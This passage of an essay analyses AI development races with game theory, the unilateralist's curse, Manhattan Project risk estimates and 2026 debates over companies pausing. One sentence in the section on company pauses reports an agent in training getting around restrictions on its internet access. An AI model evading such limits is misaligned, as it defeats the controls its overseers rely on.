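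When more laboratories race, each one adds less risk but is also less likely to win, and the second effect can be stronger. Suppose the five laboratories with independent 10 percent risks compete for one prize that every racer is equally likely to win, and ignore the chance that the catastrophe also destroys the prize. A laboratory that joins four others adds 6.6 percentage points of risk for a one-in-five chance of winning, so joining is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least about a third of what the laboratory would lose in the catastrophe. If the other four hold back, it adds 10 points of risk but is sure to win, so a prize worth a tenth of that loss is enough.

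So restraint by the others makes racing more tempting here, as in Chicken, but it makes racing less tempting if every racer can collect the full prize, as in Conitzer's game. The effect depends on how the winner's prize changes with the number of racers. This ambiguity doesn't arise with a pasture or a sea wall.

### Is AI safety a tragedy of the commons?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield make a similar but more careful claim in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI. They describe responsible development as a possible collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all cooperated but each believes it is in its own interest not to. A company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable investment in safety. It still competes, so the paper is about how much care to take, not whether to take part.

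If p is a company's estimate of the probability that its rival will cooperate, cooperation is rational when

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P,

with the usual letters for the four payoffs. Askell and colleagues derive five things that help: more trust in the rival, a larger gain from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a cooperative rival, and a worse result if both defect.

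In the weakest-link example with a prize of 0.5, a company gets −0.6 and nothing from the prize if it alone is careful, and 0.25 if both companies are careless. It would need to be more than 85 percent sure that its rival would be careful before being careful itself. If the payoff from being careful alone rose from −0.6 to −0.1, perhaps because a regulator rewarded careful companies, that threshold would fall to 70 percent. With a prize of 1, more trust would never be enough by itself. This is why Askell and colleagues consider the Stag Hunt the easier problem. Any change that solves a Prisoner's Dilemma would also solve a Stag Hunt, but some changes that solve a Stag Hunt wouldn't solve a Prisoner's Dilemma.

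They compare an AI race to pollution but leave open whether it would produce a collective action problem. Their argument assumes that the first company gains at least a moderate advantage, though they cite research suggesting that later entrants often do better. They also ask why drug companies, which gain by reaching the market early, don't abandon safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe companies pay for much of the harm.

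According to a footnote in the paper, a company won't treat a disaster as somebody else's problem if it also harms the company or its customers, though the company may still give the danger too little weight. It may also underestimate the worst cases, according to another footnote, because it can't pay more than it has. Together, these points suggest that Hardin's herdsman is a better model for some disasters than for others. If an accident cost the world a thousand times the developer's value, its owners would lose at most their company, provided they survived. Like the herdsman, they would bear a tiny share of the harm. If a catastrophe killed everyone, the owners would die too, so they would resemble the herdsman much less.

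Dasdan makes the stronger claim that AI governance has the same structure as a commons. He lists five conditions for what he calls a structural tragedy:

- Several actors decide independently.
- Each actor's choice affects the others.
- Defection is each actor's dominant choice.
- Everyone would prefer universal cooperation to universal defection.
- Nobody can easily enforce an agreement.

He proves that universal defection is then the only equilibrium. The payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma with any number of players, and the proof is sound. It is less clear that his cases meet the third condition. He includes bank runs, but a depositor wants to withdraw only if others are likely to, and he notes himself that everyone's money is safe if nobody panics. He also includes the security dilemma, although Jervis began his analysis of it with the Stag Hunt. Both cases have a second equilibrium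 in which everyone cooperates.

The problem is most serious for AI. Dasdan argues that racing is dominant because a developer gains a decisive advantage if its competitors hold back. He also argues that all developers would prefer restraint because winning has a negative expected utility "even for the victor", who would probably deploy an unsafe system. But a developer that expects winning to harm it would not want to race against competitors who held back. Racing would then not be dominant, and the tragedy would no longer be inevitable under Dasdan's proof.

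His partial answer is that if developers ignore or discount the catastrophe, racing may be the dominant strategy after all, and they would still waste money on duplicated research and bidding wars for staff. This is consistent, but the tragedy would then come from developers' beliefs about the danger, which better evidence could change.

Dasdan also calculates a "Tragedy Index", meant to measure how hard coordination is. AI governance scores 3,981, climate change 1,000 and an ordinary commons 100. He rated each condition himself as low, medium, high or extreme, gave these ratings values from 10 to 10,000, and took a geometric mean, so the exact figure means little. A worse catastrophe raises the score. In a Stag Hunt, by contrast, a worse catastrophe means that players need less trust in each other to hold back, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a greater danger can make firms slow down.

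The comparison with a commons works best for harms that build up gradually and fall mostly on outsiders. Askell and colleagues give the example of lost trust in online sources. Many AI systems may each contribute a little to this loss, and no single company is clearly responsible for it. The comparison also works when a developer expects to lose less from the catastrophe than it would gain from the prize, but the racers' combined losses would be greater than that gain.

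Treating the catastrophe as a commons problem can suggest the wrong remedy if a single developer could cause it. The owners of a pasture can divide it into private plots, so that each herdsman bears all the damage his own animals do. Nobody can confine the harm from an escaped AI system to the developer that built it. A pasture may also survive if most users follow the rules, but the world remains in danger until every developer that could cause the catastrophe stops or learns to control its system.

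## What changes when nobody knows how large the risk is?

In most of the models so far, every actor has the same figure for the danger. Real actors have to estimate it, and they have no past cases to count if the catastrophe has never happened. The physicists who built the first atomic bombs faced this problem in 1942, when one of them suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

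### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Edward Teller was one of about eight physicists at a meeting in Berkeley who hoped to use the heat of an atomic bomb to make deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse and release even more energy. He asked what the same heat would do to the nitrogen in the air, since nitrogen nuclei also release energy when they react with each other. If each reaction heated the air enough to cause more, the fire could spread around the planet. Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division, told this story in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

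J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed and took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men concluded they needed more experiments to confirm that the air was safe. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely, and recalled that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

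In 1946, the year after the first test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller calculation in a classified report, LA-602. They compared the rate at which fusion would add energy to the hot air with the rate at which radiation would carry it away. A fire can spread only if the gain is larger than the loss. They found that the loss was always larger, although the margin shrank as the temperature rose. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they used assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured this with a new accelerator and found that fusion was less likely than in the report's assumptions. For security reasons, nobody told these physicists directly why the data mattered.

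LA-602 uses an energy balance to show that ignition can't happen if its assumptions are right. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that Konopinski and his colleagues mentioned a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and recommended more work. They didn't put a number on it, though people often say that the physicists calculated the probability of ignition and found it to be very small.

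### Three in a million

In 1959, the novelist Pearl S. Buck described a conversation with Compton in a magazine. She wrote that Compton told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage.

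When Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the number in 1975, Bethe wrote that ignition was impossible and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Kent doubts that she had, because Compton could easily have corrected her and, as far as Kent knows, never did. When Kent asked Bethe about it through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations. Compton may therefore have said what Buck reported without any calculation behind it.

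According to Time, Bethe had once told a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely", a less categorical claim than "impossible".

If Compton did set this limit, it reflected how he valued the possible outcomes. Someone who would accept a risk of up to three in a million to get the bomb treats the end of humanity as about 330,000 times as bad as the bomb is good. With a limit of 10 percent, they would treat it as only 9 times as bad.

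Compton's limit is so low that the risk might exceed it even with a convincing argument for safety. Suppose the physicists had seen a one in a thousand chance of a serious mistake in their calculation, and a one in a hundred chance of ignition given such a mistake. The risk would have been one in 100,000, more than three times the limit.

Kent was writing about a later case, a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that it could create a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists reasoned that if such matter formed easily, natural collisions in space would already have destroyed many stars. They used the survival of stars to calculate an upper limit on the risk, which was two in a hundred million over the collider's ten years of operation.

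With six billion people alive, this limit allows an expected 120 deaths. Another group's most cautious limit, one in 100,000, allows 60,000. The true risk could be far below either limit, and the physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think the collider was safe. Kent objects that they called such limits comfortable without first asking what risk would be acceptable. He calculates that an acceptable risk consistent with existing policy on radiation would be about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. He wants people to agree on the acceptable risk before an experiment, and he wants experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate.

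### When nobody agrees what the disaster would be

The bomb's designers at least agreed on what the disaster would look like. Conitzer describes three levels of outcome that people seem to have in mind for recursive self-improvement.

At the first level, AI is much stronger than today's. It breaks into computer systems and proves theorems but seldom acts outside the digital world. At the second, AI runs factories and robots, though it still reasons in terms that people can follow. At the third, it understands the world in ways that people can't, so they couldn't give a useful opinion on its decisions even if it asked for one.

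Each level calls for different precautions. Better computer security would help at the first level but might be almost irrelevant at the third. Conitzer isn't sure how anyone would argue that the second level is likely and the third is not.

People who have worked at the same company can disagree about this. Conitzer cites a post from Anthropic suggesting that most people would still feel change at the pace of slow processes such as elections and long-term drug studies. He also cites Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

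### Rivals who disagree about the risk

An actor that doesn't know r can still compare its choices. The payoffs in Conitzer's game change in proportion to r, so only the average of r's possible values, weighted by their probabilities, matters. If a developer is 90 percent sure that r is 0.5 but sees a 10 percent chance that it is 20, the average is 2.45. The developer should then not race alone, even though it is 90 percent sure that it would benefit from racing. An actor therefore shouldn't treat an unknown risk as a small one, because the worst cases can determine which choice is better.

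Rivals with different averages for r are playing different games. Suppose developer A puts r at 1/4, developer B puts it at 3/2, and both think the risks add up. Racing is then A's dominant choice and abstaining is B's, so A races alone and expects to gain 3/4, while B expects to lose 3/2. A promise from B to hold back wouldn't change A's choice, because A isn't racing out of distrust.

If A and B both think the risks have a common cause, B's best reply to A, the optimist, is to race too, even though B considers the whole project a mistake and would never have started the race. A third developer that sees both racing might wrongly conclude that both think the danger is small.

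B could try to change A's mind, but it would need evidence that A accepts. It could also pay A to stop. A expects to gain 3/4 by racing alone, and B expects to lose 3/2 if A does, so a payment of 1 would leave each better off by its own estimate. But A would have a reason to exaggerate its optimism, and other developers could start projects just to be paid to stop.

### The unilateralist's curse

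When many actors could each go ahead alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this causes trouble even if every actor cares only about the common good. In their model, each actor estimates the value of an initiative, with some random error, and acts if it judges that the initiative would do more good than harm. If the initiative is harmful, one actor that overestimates its value by enough will go ahead and cause the harm.

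Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one to do it. In 1859, the landowner Thomas Austin released some, thinking that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The more actors there are, the more likely it is that at least one misjudges the risk, just as an accident becomes more likely with more laboratories. If ten actors each have an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a harmful act to be safe, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. With twenty actors, it is about 64 percent.

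In a model by Bostrom and colleagues, each actor's estimate of an initiative's value is the true value plus an error drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the errors, is 1. If the true value is −1, each actor has a 16 percent chance of judging it to be positive. With four actors, the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50 percent. If the standard deviation were 2, that chance would be 77 percent, so poorer evidence makes it more likely that somebody goes ahead by mistake.

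As a group making independent estimates grows, the highest estimate tends to move further above the truth, even though the average tends to get closer to it. Only the highest estimate matters here, so a larger group won't necessarily make fewer mistakes. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who has overestimated the item most.

The curse also works in reverse if any single actor can block something good. Suppose ten countries must all ratify a treaty that would benefit them all, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it harmful. The treaty then has a 40 percent chance of failing. A moratorium that requires everyone's consent can fail because one party misjudges it, just as a technology that anyone can deploy can be released because one party misjudges it.

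### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each actor would become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the effect. They suggest three ways to do this.

The actors can share and discuss their evidence, but this may be slow and may not end the disagreement. Sharing it can also be dangerous when the evidence is itself hazardous, as with instructions for making a virus more contagious.

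Actors can also correct their own estimates without talking to each other. A careful bidder at an auction asks what the item is probably worth if everyone else thinks it is worth less, and then lowers the bid. An actor can likewise ask what an initiative is probably worth if all the other actors value it less. If the true values are spread around zero with the same standard deviation as the errors, two actors should each require an estimate of at least 0.54 before acting, and four actors should each require at least 1.

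The third approach restricts what the actors do without changing what they believe. They can follow existing laws, hold a vote, or let one member decide. Even an arbitrary choice of member, such as the tallest in an example from Bostrom and colleagues, removes the curse, because one person's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. In 1974, American microbiologists restricted their own work by adopting a moratorium on combining DNA from different organisms. It lasted until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in 1975.

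The table applies their assumptions to four actors. An initiative's true value is −1 in the harmful case and +1 in the beneficial one.

| Rule | Harmful initiative goes ahead | Beneficial initiative goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each actor follows its own judgment | 50% | 99.9% |
| Each acts only if its estimate is above 1 | 9% | 94% |
| One chosen actor decides | 16% | 84% |
| Three of the four must agree | 1% | 88% |

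The vote is the best protection against the harmful initiative, but it also stops the beneficial one 12 percent of the time. That would be reasonable to accept if the harm were a global catastrophe and the actors could vote again later.

These results depend on the actors making independent errors. If all ten actors in the earlier example relied on the same flawed study, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a harmful act would be 5 percent instead of 40. A vote would not help then, because the majority would make the same mistake. AI developers probably share some of their errors, since they read the same research.

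Other actors' restraint can also be evidence of danger. Suppose an act is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and each of five actors judges it correctly 80 percent of the time. If one thinks it is safe and the other four have held back because they think it is harmful, the odds are 64 to 1 that it is harmful. The actor that thinks it is safe should usually change its mind. A rival's decision to race is much weaker evidence of safety, because the rival may be racing only because others are.

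### Objections to conformity

Bostrom and colleagues admit that the principle might have done harm if people had always followed it. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most people with access to them presumably disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than those who did damage. They also accept that the curse may have been good for humanity overall, if other pressures had made people too reluctant to act alone.

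The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up this concession. It lists people who did good by defying those around them, such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis. It argues that loyalty, punishment and lack of funding already hold back most people who would act alone, and that another rule in favor of conformity would slow progress further. The essay makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but argues that people in those areas already understand the dangers.

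One reader replied in the comments that acting alone could be good until it suddenly isn't. A list of past benefits is weak evidence about a catastrophe that could happen only once, because nobody would survive to record it.

Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on *Racing to the Precipice*, accepts the theory in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) but thinks society often deals with the problem already. He gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such dangers. Similarly, most entrepreneurs are too optimistic, but their failures do limited damage.

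He thinks the curse matters most where such protection is missing, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. In 2016 he thought all three descriptions fit future AI, though not the AI of the time. His argument suggests checking whether anyone would catch the mistake before it did serious harm. A drug trial would catch it, but nobody could withdraw an AI system that had already escaped its makers' control.

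Deciding who votes is also difficult. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act leaves out everyone else who would suffer the consequences. It may also leave out actors who could have developed the technology but decided long ago that it was a bad idea. A vote among the companies now building the most advanced AI would have this bias, because anyone who thought it too dangerous to build had a reason not to start such a company.

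The principle is also harder to follow in a race. Actors in the model gain nothing by going ahead themselves, so an actor that realizes it is probably too optimistic has good reason to stop. A racer wants the prize, which gives it a reason to continue and may also make it slow to accept that its estimate of the risk is too low. Even if it stops, the others can still make the mistake. With ten actors and a 5 percent chance of error each, one actor that never goes ahead lowers the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake only from 40 to 37 percent.

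### Not knowing where the danger begins

Actors may also be unsure how far they can go before a catastrophe becomes possible. This can weaken their restraint more than uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be.

Ten developers can each take one more step and gain 1 by doing so. If the total number of steps goes over a limit, a catastrophe occurs and each developer loses 10.

Suppose everyone knows that the limit is five. Once five developers have taken the step, a sixth would gain 1 and lose 10, so it holds back. There is also a bad equilibrium in which all ten take the step, because if one held back, the other nine would still exceed the limit. As in a Stag Hunt, the developers need to trust each other enough to reach the better result. If they thought they were equally likely to lose 5 or 15 in a catastrophe, the average loss would still be 10 and they would make the same choices.

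Now suppose the developers know the damage but not the limit, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10, so the average is still five. Each step now raises the chance of a catastrophe by one eleventh, an expected loss of 0.91 to the developer that takes it. This is less than the gain of 1, so every developer takes the step whatever the others do. The chance of a catastrophe is then 91 percent, and each developer expects to lose about 8.1 after counting its gain. They would all have done better if nobody had taken the step. The game has become a Prisoner's Dilemma, so trust alone no longer solves it.

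A known limit has a disadvantage in a race. Only five developers can take the step safely, so each has a reason to hurry to be one of them. An agreement would have to settle who gets those places as well as where the limit lies.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep level with safety research because they know exactly where the safe level is. Without that knowledge, two firms could both exceed the safe level while trying to stay within it, and neither could easily tell whether the other had broken an agreement or had only estimated the level differently.

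## Does "someone else will do it anyway" justify joining?

Someone who thinks a technology is too dangerous may still build it because they believe someone else will do it anyway. Philosophers call this a replaceability argument. If the person refused, a replacement would do the same work, so refusing would achieve nothing. The argument needs three premises: rivals will go ahead whether or not this person joins, the person's project adds little to the danger, and joining does some good, such as making a more careful winner likelier or bringing more money to safety research.

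An actor that cares only about itself hardly needs this argument. In Conitzer's game, if its rival is racing, such an actor races too whenever the prize is larger than the extra damage it would suffer from its own project, even if the rest of the world suffers far more. The argument matters to people who want to reduce the danger for everyone and think they can do so by joining the race.

### What a careful newcomer adds

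Suppose only the winner's system could cause a catastrophe, and the companies already racing would build one with a 20 percent risk of doing so. A newcomer would build one with a 10 percent risk and has a 30 percent chance of winning. If the newcomer joins and the others carry on as before, the total risk falls from 20 percent to 17 percent (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20).

But another competitor also puts pressure on the rest. If their risk rises to x percent, joining still lowers the total only if

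0.3 × 10 + 0.7x < 20, which means x < 24.3.

So a rise of just over 4 percentage points would cancel the benefit. The table shows how this limit depends on the newcomer, with the others always starting at 20 percent.

| Newcomer's own risk | Newcomer's chance of winning | Others' risk must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 30% | 24.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 21.1% |
| 15% | 30% | 22.1% |
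| 20% | 30% | 20.0% |

A newcomer that will probably lose has almost no margin, because it adds pressure and rarely gets to build the safer system. It may also underestimate its own risk. Several companies can each believe they are the careful one, and they can't all be right. If the newcomer's true risk is 15 percent, perhaps because it has to hurry too, the margin falls by half.

The case for joining is much weaker if losing projects can also cause the catastrophe. If the existing projects carry a combined risk of 20 percent and a newcomer adds an independent risk of 10 percent, the total rises to 28 percent. To keep the total at 20 percent, the newcomer would have to reduce the others' risk to about 11 percent, for example by giving them better safety methods.

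This assumes that the others never stop. Suppose the newcomer stays out and publicly explains why, which creates some chance that everyone stops and the danger disappears. Staying out is then safer than joining if that chance is above 15 percent, even if joining would have put no pressure on anyone. If joining would have raised the others' risk to 22 percent, a chance of 8 percent is enough. The same figures apply to a careful company that has already joined and is considering whether to leave.

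Anthropic resembles this newcomer. Amodei calls its strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure leads rivals to adopt them. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), calls this a "cool dynamic" but adds that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which leads others to do the same. Anthropic may therefore reduce the risk from its rivals by setting an example and increase it by racing, and we can't tell from recruiting stories which effect is larger.

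### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project began with a strong version of the first premise. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized.

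By 1942, however, the German army had concluded that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war. Research continued on a much smaller scale, mostly toward a reactor. The Allies didn't know this. In November 1944 Alsos, an American mission that followed the advancing armies to investigate German science, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having a bomb. The Manhattan Project continued and tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

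The physicist Joseph Rotblat began working on the atomic bomb in Britain because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalls that James Chadwick, who led the British scientists at Los Alamos, told him in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and was gone by Christmas. When he asked colleagues why they stayed, they gave reasons that did not depend on a German bomb. Some were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared that leaving would hurt their careers.

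Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project could hardly influence anyone, because he had agreed to keep his real reason secret and to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. It is therefore poor evidence that resigning achieves nothing.

Starting the project may still have been right, because in 1939 even a small chance that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first was a serious reason to act. But the physicists mainly feared losing to an enemy, and that fear ended before the work did. Rotblat also came to doubt that an Allied bomb would have deterred Hitler. He thought that Hitler, facing defeat in his bunker, would probably have ordered the destruction of London whatever the retaliation.

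The project also helped the next rival. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb, in 1949, was a close copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki.

### How fast a follower goes without a leader

American AI developers now talk about China much as the physicists talked about Germany. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026), Chinese companies are about six or seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't benefit from American work. They can train their models on the outputs of American models, which developers call distillation. They can also copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and spies can steal unpublished work.

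If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would have to wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap might barely change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the US lead, but probably not eliminate it. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) likewise expect a US slowdown to slow China, because China would have weaker models to copy and worse algorithms to steal.

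These estimates depend on how much of China's progress comes from following, and they don't suggest that China would stop. But they do weaken the argument that someone else will do it anyway, because a rival that goes ahead at half the speed leaves more time for safety research than one that doesn't slow down.

How useful that time is depends on how long safety research needs. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race.

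Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first is a version of "someone else will do it anyway". Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether he would favor a pause that included everyone. If he would oppose even that, proof that China would stop too wouldn't change his mind.

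### The dispute over stopping alone

In autumn 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*. SURA, his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is the view that companies worried about catastrophe must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. It also holds that their employees should quit even if they think their company is better than its competitors, and that a country that takes the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others won't.

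Alexander's first choice is a pause that everyone joins, which he calls Plan A. His second is a pause among the companies that care most about safety. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), a dialogue on his blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter of pausing proposes that the United States and China pause together, and the opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead while America paused.

If neither happens, he wants Plan C available, in which the careful companies would build a lead over the rest, use it to make one system safe, and release that system just before the others caught up. He fears that a campaign to make careful companies stop would destroy this fallback and leave the last stage of the race to the least careful companies.

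Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander is attacking the weakest version of a unilateral pause. A company could stop training more capable models and move its staff to safety research and existing products. It would resume training if its pause didn't persuade others to join. It could also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that fits everybody.

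A temporary pause needs much less trust than a permanent one. In Conitzer's Stag Hunt, a player must be more than two thirds sure that its rival will hold back before it does so permanently, and mutual racing leaves each player 1/2 worse off than mutual restraint. Suppose one player can pause, see whether the other follows, and resume if it doesn't, and that pausing lowers its payoff by 0.05. The pause is then worthwhile if the other is more than 10 percent likely to follow. This assumes that the pausing player can see what its rival does and doesn't fall too far behind, and that the rival prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the rival might welcome the pause and keep racing.

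Irving argues that a company's promise to pause only once others do isn't necessarily easier to obtain than a pause, though the promise may look safer. The company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies seldom do.

Mowshowitz answers Alexander more bluntly. He thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to, and he "fully" rejects the excuse that someone else would do the evil thing. He accepts what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause may well not happen and that much of the hope then rests on what companies do without one. But he disagrees with Alexander about resignations and public warnings, which he expects to help the campaign for a pause and perhaps even improve Plan C.

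Alexander thinks that a really good version of Plan C would have more than a 90 percent chance of working, which would put a careful winner's risk below the 10 percent in the example above. Oliver Habryka disagreed, finding it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve the problem alone with a lead of six to twelve months. If Habryka is right, the winner may be hardly safer than the companies it beat, and the reason for joining disappears.

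Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raises a different objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that Plan C amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist calls to win the race, because in both cases people who think they are the good side speed up to get there before the bad side. He judges a rule by whether the world would be better if everyone followed it. Plan C fails this test because rivals who also trusted their own intentions would all speed up.

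Alexander replied with analogies, which *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes at length. Alexander thinks war is evil but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender. He wants all countries to give up nuclear weapons together, but doesn't think any country should do so while its enemies keep theirs. Pace responds by imagining a group of Mexican citizens who arm themselves to overthrow the government before the drug cartels can, promising to restore democracy afterward. He asks whether a government that had defeated the cartels' plot should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

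Pace's militia is closer to the case in which every project adds danger. Ukraine's army can resist an invasion without risking everyone's death, whereas even a careful AI company's system might cause the catastrophe. Alexander's comparison with nuclear weapons is better, because keeping them does carry such a risk. But building an AI system can't deter a rival's accident the way a nuclear arsenal can deter an attack.

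In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), Joe Carlsmith calls the ability to slow or stop AI development when safety requires it "capability restraint". He works at Anthropic but writes only for himself. In his view, people who rule out restraint while admitting that humanity's survival might depend on it have accepted that, if it does, "our plan is to die".

He still thinks restraint could do more harm than good, by concentrating power in a few hands or letting authoritarian governments gain ground. Progress could also build up during a pause and then reach an unprepared society all at once. Limits on computer chips would not stop research on algorithms, which would make any chips that escaped the limits increasingly powerful. He concludes that society should at least "build the brakes", so that it can stop if stronger evidence of danger appears.

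### What happened when companies paused

AI companies did pause some of their work in 2026. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, and delayed its largest planned training run for longer, until August 28. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) calls this an expensive and admirable decision, prompted by how good the model Astra was at hacking. But she adds that safety testers later told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

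Anthropic stopped some outside security tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI paused again after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. It also shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. By November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), all three companies had newer models.

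This is some evidence that one company's pause doesn't stop the others, but it is a poor test of Irving's proposal. The companies paused mainly to repair their own safeguards after incidents or alarming test results, and they didn't offer to stay paused if rivals joined them. A model released in September had also finished most of its training before then.

The pauses are better evidence of what a company loses by stopping. In November OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's best model on one broad index of capabilities and was three points behind on another. Several weeks of interrupted work evidently hadn't put OpenAI out of the race, though a pause of a year might have.

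Meanwhile, the companies' written commitments had moved toward the replaceability argument. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI had changed its rules in 2025 so that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. If several companies have such clauses, one company's shortcut can lead all the others to loosen their standards.

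In November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz saw no explanation of how the company would find this out in time.

A shutdown would be a much stronger signal than any of these pauses. *a frontier ai company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments could hardly ignore a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that closed because it feared causing human extinction. No leading AI company has tried this. Unlike a pause, a shutdown would be nearly impossible to reverse if nobody else responded, because the staff would soon be working elsewhere, perhaps for less careful rivals.

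### Acts that seem to make no difference

In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams described a case that fits the replaceability argument almost exactly. George, an unemployed chemist, opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, a more eager chemist will take the job and push the research harder. If only results matter, George should accept. Williams thought this view neglected the special responsibility each person has for what they do themselves. One can reply that keeping George's conscience clean would not help the weapons' victims.

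Jonathan Glover examined this argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat, and each bandit steals one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can now claim that he hasn't noticeably harmed anyone. Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the total harm.

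A company in a crowded race can't dismiss its share of the danger just because the share is small. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), similarly warns against ignoring tiny chances when very many people are at risk. A newcomer that adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people adds eight million expected deaths.

Each of Glover's bandits takes something, however, whereas a replaceable actor may change nothing. Parfit considers two people who shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed. Neither makes the victim worse off, since the other's shot would have been fatal anyway. Parfit argues that each still acts wrongly, because together they kill someone who would have lived if neither had fired. Companies whose risks have a common cause are in much the same position. Each can correctly say that the danger would exist without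 it, and this can be true of every company even if the catastrophe happens.

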